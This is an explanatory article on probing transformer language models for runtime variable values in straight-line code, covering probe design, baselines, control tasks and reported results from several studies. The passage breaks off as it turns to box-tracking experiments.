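# Probing Language Models for Runtime Variable Values While They Read Code

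## Program states and what a model holds while reading

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Models trained on source code can often predict what a short program will print without running it. Researchers want to know whether a model computes the values of the program's variables along the way or gets its answer some other way. They look for those values in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, mainly with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, here a variable's value, from the activations.

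The printed answer alone cannot show whether a model tracks variable values, because shortcuts often give the right answer. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model on 17-line programs that consist of assignments such as `k = 2` and `j = k`, with a question about one variable at the end. Partway through training, the model gave the right value for 56% of the programs, largely by repeating the number on the first or second line. It later learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy rose above 99%.

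### An example program

One short Python program serves as the example from here on:

```
a = 3
b = a + 2
a = b - 4
c = a + b
print(c)
```

A program state is the value of every variable at one moment of a program's execution. The example passes through these states:

| After the line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 3` | 3 | – | – |
| `b = a + 2` | 3 | 5 | – |
| `a = b - 4` | 1 | 5 | – |
| `c = a + b` | 1 | 5 | 6 |

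The last line prints 6 and does not change the state. The execution trace is the list of states in the order execution produces them. The example is straight-line code, meaning it has no loops, branches or calls, so each line runs once, in reading order.

Some definitions of program state include more than the variables' values. Virginia Tech's programming languages course, *CS 3304*, adds input and output. *Debugging code world models* (2026) adds control-flow state, roughly a record of where execution has reached. Neither addition matters much here, since the example takes no input and runs its lines in order from top to bottom.

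Line 3 is the difficult one because it gives `a` a second value. A model that did not update `a` would still have 3 for it on line 4, so it would add 3 and 5 and answer 8. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used arithmetic problems that otherwise look much like the example, but they kept each variable's value constant within a problem. Their problems therefore don't test whether a model uses a variable's new value instead of its old one.

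The value of `b` depends on the first value of `a`, the second value of `a` depends on `b`, and `c` depends on both `b` and the second value of `a`. Anyone who follows the program as written therefore does three sums in a row, each using the result of the one before.

### Runtime values and static properties

Many facts about a variable don't depend on the specific numbers in the program. In the example, all three variables are integers, the program assigns `a` twice, and `c` depends on the other two. These are static properties, which a reader can establish from the text without running anything. Replacing the 3 on line 1 with a 7 leaves them unchanged but changes all the runtime values: `b` becomes 9, the second value of `a` becomes 5, and the program prints 14.

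A variable's role is a static property, like its type, but less obviously so because it describes how the variable behaves over time. A "stepper", for instance, moves through a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best candidate so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) assigned such roles to 1.7 million variables using rules that work on the source text alone. They then fitted probes to five models to distinguish variables that have a given role from similar variables that lack it. The probes reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for an uninformative score. For most-wanted holders, the probes reached 0.95, but a classifier that saw only the characters of the code reached 0.90. Much of the information about roles is on the surface of the code, so a probe that finds a role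 is little evidence that the model has worked out any values.

Runtime values can also appear in the program's text. The 3 in the example's first state is written on line 1, where it can simply be copied. The values 5, 1 and 6 appear nowhere in the text, which makes them much better targets for a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows how much this matters on real code. It reports probes for the final value of a variable in four code models. No probe clearly beat a guess restricted to the values already visible in the prompt, which is right about 31% of the time, even though in three of the four models the probe was right 2.8 to 3.7 times as often as a blind guess over all the candidate values.

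### Where a value could sit

The models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only variant as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though it notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the design at length. A short outline is enough to show where a variable's value might be.

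The model first splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a name, a number or a symbol. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's vector twice. An attention component brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. A feed-forward component then works on the result at that one token. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for token *i* in layer *l* is:

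```
m(i, l) = h(i, l-1) + Attention[ h(1, l-1), ..., h(i, l-1) ]
h(i, l) = m(i, l) + FeedForward[ m(i, l) ]
```

The vector *h(i, l)* is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. One run of the input through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one next token.

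The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. If every name, number, symbol and line break counts as one token, the example program has 26 tokens, and a model of that size would produce 832 hidden states while reading it. Any of them could in principle carry a variable's value.

The first line of the rule excludes many of these places, because attention for token *i* covers only tokens 1 to *i*. When the model processes the `b` at the start of line 2, it has not yet read the expression `a + 2`, so no layer can compute the 5 there. The earliest token where the model can compute it is the `2` at the end of the line.

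Vasson and colleagues ran into this limit when probing for variable roles. They edited programs to remove a variable's role, then checked whether the probe scored the original above the edited version. Chance accuracy on this test is 0.5. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 0.495 and 0.594 at the variable's own name in the assignment, and between 0.790 and 0.915 at the end of the same statement. An experimenter who reads the hidden state at the wrong token may therefore conclude that a model lacks information that it has one expression later.

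Reassignment also works differently in a transformer than in a computer. When a computer runs line 3 of the example, the 1 overwrites the 3 in memory. In a transformer, the hidden states on line 1 are the same whether or not line 3 follows, so any record of `a = 3` stays where it was. At the `a` on line 4, the attention component has to draw on line 3 rather than line 1. If it draws on line 1, the model gets 8.

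The order of a prompt can matter for the same reason. In most tests the question comes after the program or list, so the model cannot use the question when it processes the program or list. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the whole prompt twice, so that tokens in the second copy could draw on everything in the first, including the question. Across seven models and several benchmarks, with the models told not to reason in text, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. On a task that involved finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length cannot explain the gain. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the standard design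 still has the restriction on attention that motivated the test.

Experiments differ in which tokens they probe. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states at each layer for the prompt's final token, the only one that can draw on the entire input. Kudo and colleagues instead fitted a separate probe for every combination of token, layer and variable, which shows when each value first becomes available as the model reads the text.

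### The two questions

Researchers study two questions. The first is whether a model's hidden states contain values such as the 5, the 1 and the 6, and if so, at which tokens and in which layers. The second is how many steps the model can complete before it must answer, where a step is one lookup or operation needed to determine the queried value.

The second question arises because a forward pass has a fixed depth. By the rule above, attention in layer *l* draws on hidden states from layer *l*−1. Suppose, using invented layer numbers, that the 5 first appears on line 2 after layer 10. The tokens on line 3 can use it in layer 11 at the earliest, and if the 1 is ready there after layer 13, the tokens on line 4 cannot use it until layer 14. Whatever the actual numbers, the steps must happen in this order. A longer chain of such steps needs more layers, but the model has the same number however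 long the program is. Writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer, known as chain of thought, partly avoids this limit because each token the model writes gets its own forward pass.

Chen and colleagues distinguish between answers that a probe can recover from a hidden state and answers that the model's remaining layers can turn into output. A value may well be present in a hidden state but appear too late, or in the wrong form, for those layers to use.

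### Early work, 2014 to 2024

Researchers were training neural networks to execute code before the transformer existed. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM to read short Python programs character by character and produce the number they print. An LSTM is an earlier kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. One of the programs sets `j` to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds two more constants and prints 25011. The network read each program only once, so Zaremba and Sutskever excluded programs that a single pass could not evaluate, such as those with nested loops. Their accuracy figures are generous because the network was given the correct earlier digits when predicting each digit of the answer. Even so, for `print((5997-738))`, where the answer is 5259, the network with the best overall training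 schedule gave 5229. Zaremba and Sutskever judged the network only by its output, and they acknowledged that they did not know how heavily it relied on memorization. Later projects included the intermediate states in the training text. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) traces this work from Nye and colleagues (2021) to *CWM* (2025), a model whose training data include the line-by-line values of local variables in more than 120 million Python functions.

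Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed the hidden states of T5 as it read stories instead of code. One set of texts described somebody draining, pouring and mixing beakers of colored liquid, and the other came from a text adventure game. A linear probe recovered the complete final situation in 14% of the beaker texts and 54% of the game texts, whereas assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have been right in 0% and 10%. To test whether the model used this information, they took a text in which one beaker ended up empty and replaced the vectors for a second beaker with vectors from a text in which that second beaker was empty. The share of T5's continuations consistent with both beakers being empty rose to 75%, from 38% or less without the replacement. An important difference from the models above is that T5 has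 an encoder, in which tokens attend in both directions, so the vectors for a beaker's opening description could reflect what happened to it several sentences later, which is impossible in a decoder-only model.

Jin and Rinard (2024) applied the method to code in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on straight-line programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid, but omitted the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs. Linear probes for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle scored 63%, while probes that were small two-layer networks scored 82%.

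Jin and Rinard tested whether the hidden states held only a list of commands, which the probes had learned to execute. They changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then recomputed the program states and trained new probes to predict them from the old hidden states. If the probes had been executing the commands, the new meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones. Instead, the linear probe's score fell to 53% and the two-layer probe's to 76%. These drops count against that explanation, though less heavily for the stronger two-layer probe.

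Jin and Rinard probed their model while it generated programs, not while it read them. Each hidden state in their data was the one the model used to choose its next command, and the probe had to predict the robot's situation after that command. The model also had the desired final grid in its prompt, so its hidden states may contain a plan as well as a record. The results show some sign of this, since the two-layer probes predicted the situation two commands ahead with a score of 77%, slightly above the 76% that comes from assuming no change. A model reading the example program, by contrast, is given no final state to reach and does not choose line 2.

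## Building test programs and fitting probes

Training a probe requires labeled examples, so an experimenter needs thousands of short programs and the value of every variable after each line. The experimenter first generates the programs, then runs them to get the values, splits them into training and test sets, records the model's hidden states as it reads them, and finally trains classifiers on those hidden states. Many misleading results come from the choice of programs.

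### Generating and labeling the programs

Most experiments start from a template. To turn the example program into one, replace its three numbers with *p*, *q* and *r* and let a generator fill them in:

```
a = p
b = a + q
a = b - r
c = a + b
```

The original program has *p* = 3, *q* = 2 and *r* = 4. The generator also picks the variable names at random. An interpreter then supplies the labels. For straight-line code, a few lines of Python are enough, because each line can run on its own:

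```
state, labels = {}, []
for line in program.splitlines():
    exec(line, {}, state)
    labels.append(dict(state))
```

In the example, the third entry in `labels` is `{'a': 1, 'b': 5}`. Programs with loops or function calls need a tracer, which runs the whole program and records the variables as it runs. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about code, takes its correct intermediate values from such traces. Each label has to specify a line as well as a variable, because `a` after line 1 and `a` after line 3 are different targets and need different probes.

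Chen and colleagues and Kudo and colleagues both restrict values to the digits 0 to 9, so every answer has the same length and the probe needs only ten classes. Chen and colleagues ran each candidate program and discarded it if the answer fell outside this range. The results may not carry over to larger numbers. Chen and colleagues did check two-digit answers, but only on 200 programs and one model.

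Random variable names prevent a probe from using the names as hints about the values. In ordinary code, a variable called `total` tends to hold a larger number than one called `i`. Kudo and colleagues drew names from the 26 letters of the alphabet. Chen and colleagues drew names from shared pools and never used a name twice in one program.

Distractor assignments, such as an extra line `d = 7` that nothing else depends on, guard against rules like "take the last number in the program". Wu, Geiger and Millière's small model did well for a while with a similar rule, repeating a number from the first two lines.

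The numbers in the template must also vary independently. If *q* and *r* stay at 2 and 4 and only *p* changes, the second value of `a` is always the first value minus 2. A probe could then read *p* from the hidden state and map 3 to 1, 4 to 2 and so on, even if the model had not calculated the second value.

Even when all three numbers vary, some values are more common than others. If *p*, *q* and *r* are digits and every variable must also be a single digit, 165 of the 1,000 possible combinations qualify. Among these, `a` after line 3 is 0 in 55, 1 in 44, 2 in 33, 3 in 22 and 4 in 11. A probe that always outputs 0 would be right a third of the time, compared with a tenth for a random guess among ten digits. The generator can correct this by keeping an equal number of programs for each value of `a`, so that the best constant guess is right only a fifth of the time.

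In 68 of the 165 combinations, the value of `a` after line 3 happens to equal *p*, *q* or *r*, so it appears in the text. Discarding those leaves 97 combinations for which copying a visible number always gives the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues did not balance their answers, though they reported how often each digit occurs. This choice is defensible, but it makes 10% the wrong baseline for their probes.

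### Dividing the data

With only 165 combinations, a training set of 10,000 programs would contain each one about 60 times under different names. If the experimenter splits the programs at random, every test program has near-copies in the training set, and a probe can succeed by memorizing the answer for each combination of numbers. Kudo and colleagues used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and made sure that no arithmetic expression, such as `1+2`, occurred in both sets.

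For the template above, comparing the text of the programs is not enough, because `b - 4` means 5 − 4 in one program and 6 − 4 in another. The experimenter has to fill in the value of `b` before comparing them. This gives 30 possible subtractions for line 3, some of which should occur only in the test set.

Related examples of real code also need to stay on the same side of the train-test split. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed models that were editing software over many steps for facts such as whether the current code passes its tests. Their data had up to ten attempts at each task, and they kept all the attempts at a task on the same side of the split. Vasson and colleagues kept copies and near-copies of a file together.

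*CodeRL+* (2025) separates training and test data less strictly. Its probes predict the final values of numerical variables in programs that the models wrote themselves. It splits the programs for each programming task 80/20, so the training and test sets share tasks. The paper uses the probes to compare three versions of one model, and the overlap presumably helps all three. But the overlap also makes the scores a poor estimate of how well the probes would do on unfamiliar programs.

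### Recording hidden states and fitting the probe

The experimenter now runs the model on each program and stores the model's hidden states. Programs from one template have the same tokens in the same order apart from the names and numbers, so token 15 is always the number at the end of line 3. That is the earliest token at which the model can compute the second value of `a`. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token and layer. With this 21-token template and a 32-layer model, that approach would need 21 × 32 = 672 probes for the second value of `a`. Chen and colleagues asked for the value of a named variable in a comment at the end of every prompt and probed only the final token, so they needed one probe per layer for each model and type of task.

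The standard probe is a linear classifier with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. For each digit *v*, the probe has a list of weights *w(v)*, as long as the hidden state *h*, and a single number *k(v)*:

```
score(v) = w(v) · h + k(v)
P(v)     = exp(score(v)) / [ exp(score(0)) + ... + exp(score(9)) ]
```

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe's output is the digit with the highest probability.

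Suppose a probe reads token 15 of the example after layer 12 and gives invented scores of 4 to the digit 1, 2 to the digit 3, and 0 to each of the other eight digits. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4, and 1 for each of the other eight, which add up to 70.0. The probability of 1 is 54.6 / 70.0 = 0.78, and the probability of the old value, 3, is 0.11. The interpreter's label for `a` after line 3 is 1, so the probe is right. Its penalty for this program is −ln 0.78 = 0.25, and training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average penalty over all the training programs.

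With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this probe has 40,970 parameters, about four for every program in a training set of 10,000. It can fit a lot of noise, so only its accuracy on the test programs counts.

A ten-way probe must output some digit even when the hidden state contains nothing about the answer. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues added an eleventh class for "no single digit" and trained it on programs that came from the same generators but had multi-digit answers.

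### Baselines for guessing and copying

The simplest check is to compare a probe's accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Kudo and colleagues used probes to predict the final answer before the model began writing out its reasoning. On one type of problem, their best probe scored exactly 17.8% in five of nine models. Five different models are unlikely to contain exactly the same amount of information about the answer, so the probes probably always predicted the most common digit, which made up 17.8% of the test set.

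Skewed labels can make a useless classifier look accurate. In Vasson and colleagues' full corpus, most variables lack any given role, so a classifier that never assigns a role is right 95.5% of the time, averaged over the roles, but it never finds a variable that has one. Skew can also lead to missed information, because the probe sees too few examples of the rarer label. Silva and colleagues' probes for whether code parses did poorly on a benchmark where more than 92% of the labels were positive, and much better on one where 52% to 57% were.

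When the correct value may appear in the prompt, the baseline has to account for copying. In one experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, each prompt pairs six names with six tasks drawn from a list of 25. A probe on the last layer correctly identified the task paired with a given name about 38% of the time. That is 9.6 times the rate for guessing among all 25 tasks, but only 2.3 times the rate for guessing among the six in the prompt.

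### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another check is to shuffle the labels, so that each program gets another program's answer, and retrain the probe. Silva and colleagues measured their probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Their best probe for whether the code passes its tests had an AUC of 0.83. With shuffled labels, the probes' AUC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing.

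Training a probe on random labels shows what it scores when there is nothing to find. Silva and colleagues also take this score as evidence that the probes aren't powerful enough to produce the main result themselves. That is less convincing, because random labels on the training programs carry no information about the test programs, so even a very powerful probe would score 0.50.

How the labels are shuffled matters when they form a sequence, as program states do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests models on tasks with a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Its control moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so each position keeps its usual mix of values. On a task with six possible states, the control probes scored between 0.175 and 0.179, almost exactly the 0.177 expected from knowing the position alone. The real probe for the transformer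 scored 0.938.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for the part of speech of English words. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. The same words appear in the training and test sets, so a probe that memorizes the random labels does well on the test. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

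A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorizing. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

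Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but was more selective on the second, at 31.4 points. The first layer may score higher only because individual words are easier to identify there.

A version for the example template would assign a random digit to each of the 30 possible subtractions on line 3, such as 7 for every 5 − 4, and let the same subtractions occur in training and test programs. If a probe can learn these random digits, it could have learned the correct results in the same way.

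According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means only that nobody can tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. The information may still be there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task itself. Its probe learned the random parts of speech with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It traces the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. If that were true, the probe should be able to learn the random labels from any hidden states.

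Some controls test for one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might detect only how early a state is. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. In all 50 cases the real probe had a higher AUC than this control, on average by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A single probe fitted to all the lines of a program that keeps adding to a total could use a similar shortcut, because the line number partly predicts the value.

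### When the probe does the arithmetic

A linear probe can subtract. Suppose the model has copied the value of `b` and the number *r* into the hidden state at the end of line 3 but has not calculated `b - r`. If the probe can recover both numbers with linear weights, it can also learn these scores:

```
score(v) = 2v × (b - r) - v²
```

For any given program, this score is highest when *v* equals `b - r`. With `b` = 5 and *r* = 4, the scores for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 0 and −3, so the probe outputs 1. The formula is linear in `b` and *r*, so an ordinary softmax probe can represent it. It also works for subtractions that never occurred in training, so keeping expressions out of the training set prevents memorized tables but not this error.

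A better check is to train a second probe, at the same token and layer, to predict `b + r`, which the program never computes. If the hidden state contains only the two operands, the sum should be about as easy to recover as the difference. Jin and Rinard's test with changed command meanings follows the same logic. It also helps to find the layers where a probe can recover the operands. If it can recover both operands from layer 3 onward but the difference only from layer 12, the probe is probably not doing the subtraction, since it could have done so at layer 3.

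An untrained model, with the same design but random weights, is also useful for comparison. Its hidden states still depend on the tokens it reads, so a probe may recover some of the visible numbers from them, but the untrained model has never learned to subtract. If the probe recovers the second value of `a` about as well from the untrained model as from the trained one, the result doesn't show that the trained model computed that value.

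### Classifiers that see only the text

A surface baseline is a classifier that takes a simple feature of the text, such as its length, as input instead of the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a model is about to write a correct program. Prompt length alone predicts this with an AUC of 0.657, while the probe reached 0.842 even after the linear effect of length was removed from the hidden states.

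Vasson and colleagues' October 2026 study of variable roles used more demanding baselines. One classifier used only short character sequences from the variable's name. Another used character sequences from the code up to the token where the probe read the hidden state, so the classifier and the probe had the same text. The researchers also paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked it, matching them for programming language and kind of declaration, and as far as possible for features such as the number of nearby loops.

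They then replaced both variables' names with neutral ones in 100 pairs per role. The name classifier's AUC fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance, so it had relied entirely on the names. The code classifier's AUC fell slightly, from 0.740 to 0.723. The probes' AUCs fell by 0.006 to 0.017 and stayed at 0.878 or above, so variable names explain little of the probes' success.

The test with programs edited to remove a role was harder. The probes picked out the original in 81% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, a modest improvement over the code classifier's 75%. They still labeled 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. The edits usually lowered the probes' scores, but often not enough to change the label.

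Runtime values should be harder than roles to predict with a surface classifier, one given only names or character sequences, provided that the generator has removed the easy clues. If such a classifier scores high, the generator has probably left clues in, and the programs need fixing before anyone interprets the probe.

### Numbers with several digits

A probe can also miss a value that is present, especially if the value is a large number. A softmax probe with one class per number can't learn to output a number that was absent from its training set. A probe that predicts the number as a quantity avoids this problem, but it has to be extremely precise. The probes in *CodeRL+*, for example, predict values rescaled to between −1 and 1 and are scored by average squared error. If a variable ranges from 0 to 1,000, an error of one is only 0.002 on that scale, so a probe could score very well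 without ever giving the exact value.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a better way to read numbers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained a separate probe for each digit position. Each probe maps the hidden state to a point in a plane, and its target for the digit *t* lies on a circle:

```
circle(t) = [ cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10) ]
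```

The angle of the predicted point gives the digit. For 375, the three targets are at 108, 252 and 180 degrees. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When Levy and Geva instead placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions, accuracy was about 1% or less.

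Much of the difference comes from the spacing. Neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart, so a prediction can be off by almost 18 degrees and still give the right digit. Neighboring numbers on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the error must stay below 0.09 degrees. The base also matters. Most bases other than 10 gave accuracies below 20%, though base 5 reached 67% and 72%. Llama's result is the more surprising of the two because its tokenizer encodes every number up to 999 as one token, so the model never receives the digits separately.

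Levy and Geva also altered Llama's internal encoding of digits. In prompts such as `375 + 0 =`, they moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% when they made a similar edit that treated the number as a single quantity. The digit encoding therefore affects the output, but the model may also encode the number in other ways. All these numbers appeared in the prompt, and the model could encode a value differently when it has to compute it.

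### Counting a value as found at any layer

A 28-layer model has 28 probes for each token, and the result can depend on how they are combined. Chen and colleagues, for example, record the first layer at which the probe is right for a given program, so a value counts as found if any of the 28 probes is right. This can easily happen by luck. If the hidden states contained nothing about the answer and each probe guessed independently among ten digits, all 28 would be wrong with probability 0.9^28, or about 5%, and at least one would be right in about 95% of programs.

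In Chen and colleagues' main model, at least one of the 28 layers was right in 94.1% to 99.9% of programs, depending on the type of task. Those figures alone are hardly evidence of anything. The accuracy of the best single layer, which is much more informative, was 72.2% for programs with nested function calls and 95.7% for programs that pass a value along unchanged.

The 95% figure assumes that layers are independent, but they aren't. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so neighboring probes read similar vectors and tend to give the same answer. If all 28 probes always agreed, they would be right by chance in only 10% of programs. But a probe that exploits skewed answers or visible numbers is right more than 10% of the time. Across Chen and colleagues' models and tasks, average accuracy in the first 15% of layers was already between 20% and 72%. If guesses were independent and right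 20% of the time, at least one layer would succeed in 99.8% of programs.

Two remedies are common. One is to count a value as found only if several consecutive layers are right. The other is to choose a single layer using separate validation programs and report only that layer's accuracy on the test programs. The table shows how often each rule would be satisfied by pure luck, with 28 layers and guesses that are right 10% of the time:

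| How the layers guess | Any layer right | Three in a row right | One layer, chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 95% | 2% | 10% |
| In seven blocks of four that always agree | 52% | 52% | 10% |
| All identically | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Requiring a correct answer at several consecutive layers filters out lucky passes very well if the layers are independent, but not at all if blocks of neighboring layers give the same answer, which is closer to how real layers behave. Chen and colleagues tried the requirement on a stricter measure, where both the probe and the model's own remaining layers must give the right answer. Of the programs that passed with one layer, 83.9% still passed with two in a row and 74.6% with three. Their main averages barely changed, which is reassuring, but the table shows why this doesn't rule out luck.

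Choosing the layer beforehand is safer, because the rate of lucky successes stays at 10% however the layers are related. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* does this in one set of experiments and uses a fixed middle layer in another. It also discards an older result whose layer was chosen by test accuracy. Vasson and colleagues averaged over four layers fixed in advance.

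Kudo and colleagues also report the layer that scores best on the test problems, but this inflates their results much less because they calculate each layer's accuracy over 2,000 problems before taking the highest. At a true accuracy of 10%, chance typically moves such an average by about 0.7 percentage points, so the best of 28 guessing probes would score 11% or 12%, compared with about 95% if the best layer were chosen separately for each problem. However, using one fixed layer misses values that appear at different depths in different programs.

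## What probes recover from straight-line code

Kudo and colleagues fitted probes to short arithmetic problems to find when each value becomes decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from a hidden state. A typical problem is `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`. Each prompt began with three similar problems with worked solutions, and the model then had to solve a fourth, also writing out its steps. Eight of the nine models made almost no mistakes, but Llama 3.2 3B solved only 38% of the hardest problems.

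### Before and after the written steps

The problems have five levels of difficulty. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters. Each percentage is the accuracy of the best probe at any token and layer, first within the problem and then within the solution the model wrote.

| Level | Example | Variable | Operations needed | In the problem | In the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
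| 1 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2` | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2 | `A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A` | A | 1 | 49.2% | 100% |
| | | B | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| 3 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3` | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| 4 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5` | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| | | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| | | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| 5 | `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2` | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
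| | | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The value of B in Level 1 appears in the problem, so the 100% accuracy there shows only that a probe can read a visible number. Within the problem, accuracy is 36% to 51% for values that need one addition or subtraction and 17% to 23% for values that need two or three. Within the solution, accuracy reaches about 95% or more for every value that the answer depends on. This is partly trivial, because a probe can copy the digit from lines such as `B = 5` in the solution. But accuracy tends to rise a few tokens before the digit appears, so copying does not explain all of it.

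Levels 2 and 3 differ only in the order of the equations. In Level 2, the model could compute both values as it reads, but in Level 3 it cannot compute A until it has read the equation for B. The easier order made little difference. The value that needs two operations scored 21.6% at one level and 17.9% at the other.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that models work out these answers while writing the solution. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states within the problem also had little effect on its final answer.

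### What the low scores mean

An accuracy of 18% is better than always guessing the most common digit only if that digit is the answer less than 18% of the time. Kudo and colleagues do not report this frequency, but for A in Level 3 it is probably 17.8%, the score that five of the models share. Similarly, five models scored 18.1% for A in Level 5, and four scored 22.6% for B. These are also Qwen2.5-7B's scores. The probes recovered essentially nothing for four of the five values in the table that need two or three operations. Only B in Level 2 is noticeably above the score that recurs across models, at 21.6% against 17.8%.

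The scores for one operation are well above any such baseline, but they are ambiguous. The 50% for B in Level 3 could mean that the model has computed 2 + 3 in about half the problems, or that the hidden state contains the 2 and the 3 and the probe adds them. There are 110 ways to add or subtract two digits and get a single digit, 55 of each kind. A probe that always added the two numbers would be right for all 55 additions and for the 10 subtractions of zero, or 59% of the time if all 110 were equally common. Across the nine models, the scores for B in Level 3 range from 28.9% to 67.4%.

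The form of the solved examples also affects how much probes recover. Kudo and colleagues repeated the Level 3 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with examples that gave only the final answer, so the model had to answer without writing out steps. It got 77.8% of the problems right. Within the problem, B was now decodable at 69.1% instead of 50.5%, and A at 40.8% instead of 17.9%. The figures in the table, which come from prompts that led the model to write out the steps, therefore underestimate what it can compute while reading.

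Even in the direct version, probes could decode A from the problem tokens much less often than the model answered correctly. The gap closed only after the question, in the answer tokens, where the best probe for A reached 80.7%. This suggests that much of the computation happens at the very end.

### Two hypotheses

There are two main ideas about how a model works out a variable's value from a list of assignments. The first is that it updates a full program state line by line. By the end of line 3 of the example program, some hidden state would contain both `a` = 1 and `b` = 5, whatever the program prints later. The second is that the model reads each line largely in isolation, and attention combines the lines that `c` depends on only when the model reaches the query, `print(c)`.

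The late appearance of A in Kudo and colleagues' problems fits the second idea. The evidence from C, the unneeded variable in Level 4, is less clear. Kudo and colleagues note that C was never more than 44% decodable in Qwen2.5-7B, and suggest that the model does not derive values it has no use for. But B, which the answer depends on, was only 47.7% decodable within the problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, C was slightly more decodable than B, at 64.4% against 62.8%. These models seem to process both variables about equally while reading, and the difference appears when they start to write.

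These problems also leave out reassignment, the hardest part of tracking a state.

### Boxes whose contents change

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two hypotheses on texts in which the state changes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, continues with up to 12 operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". A box is like a variable that holds a set of objects, though the texts are in English and involve no arithmetic.

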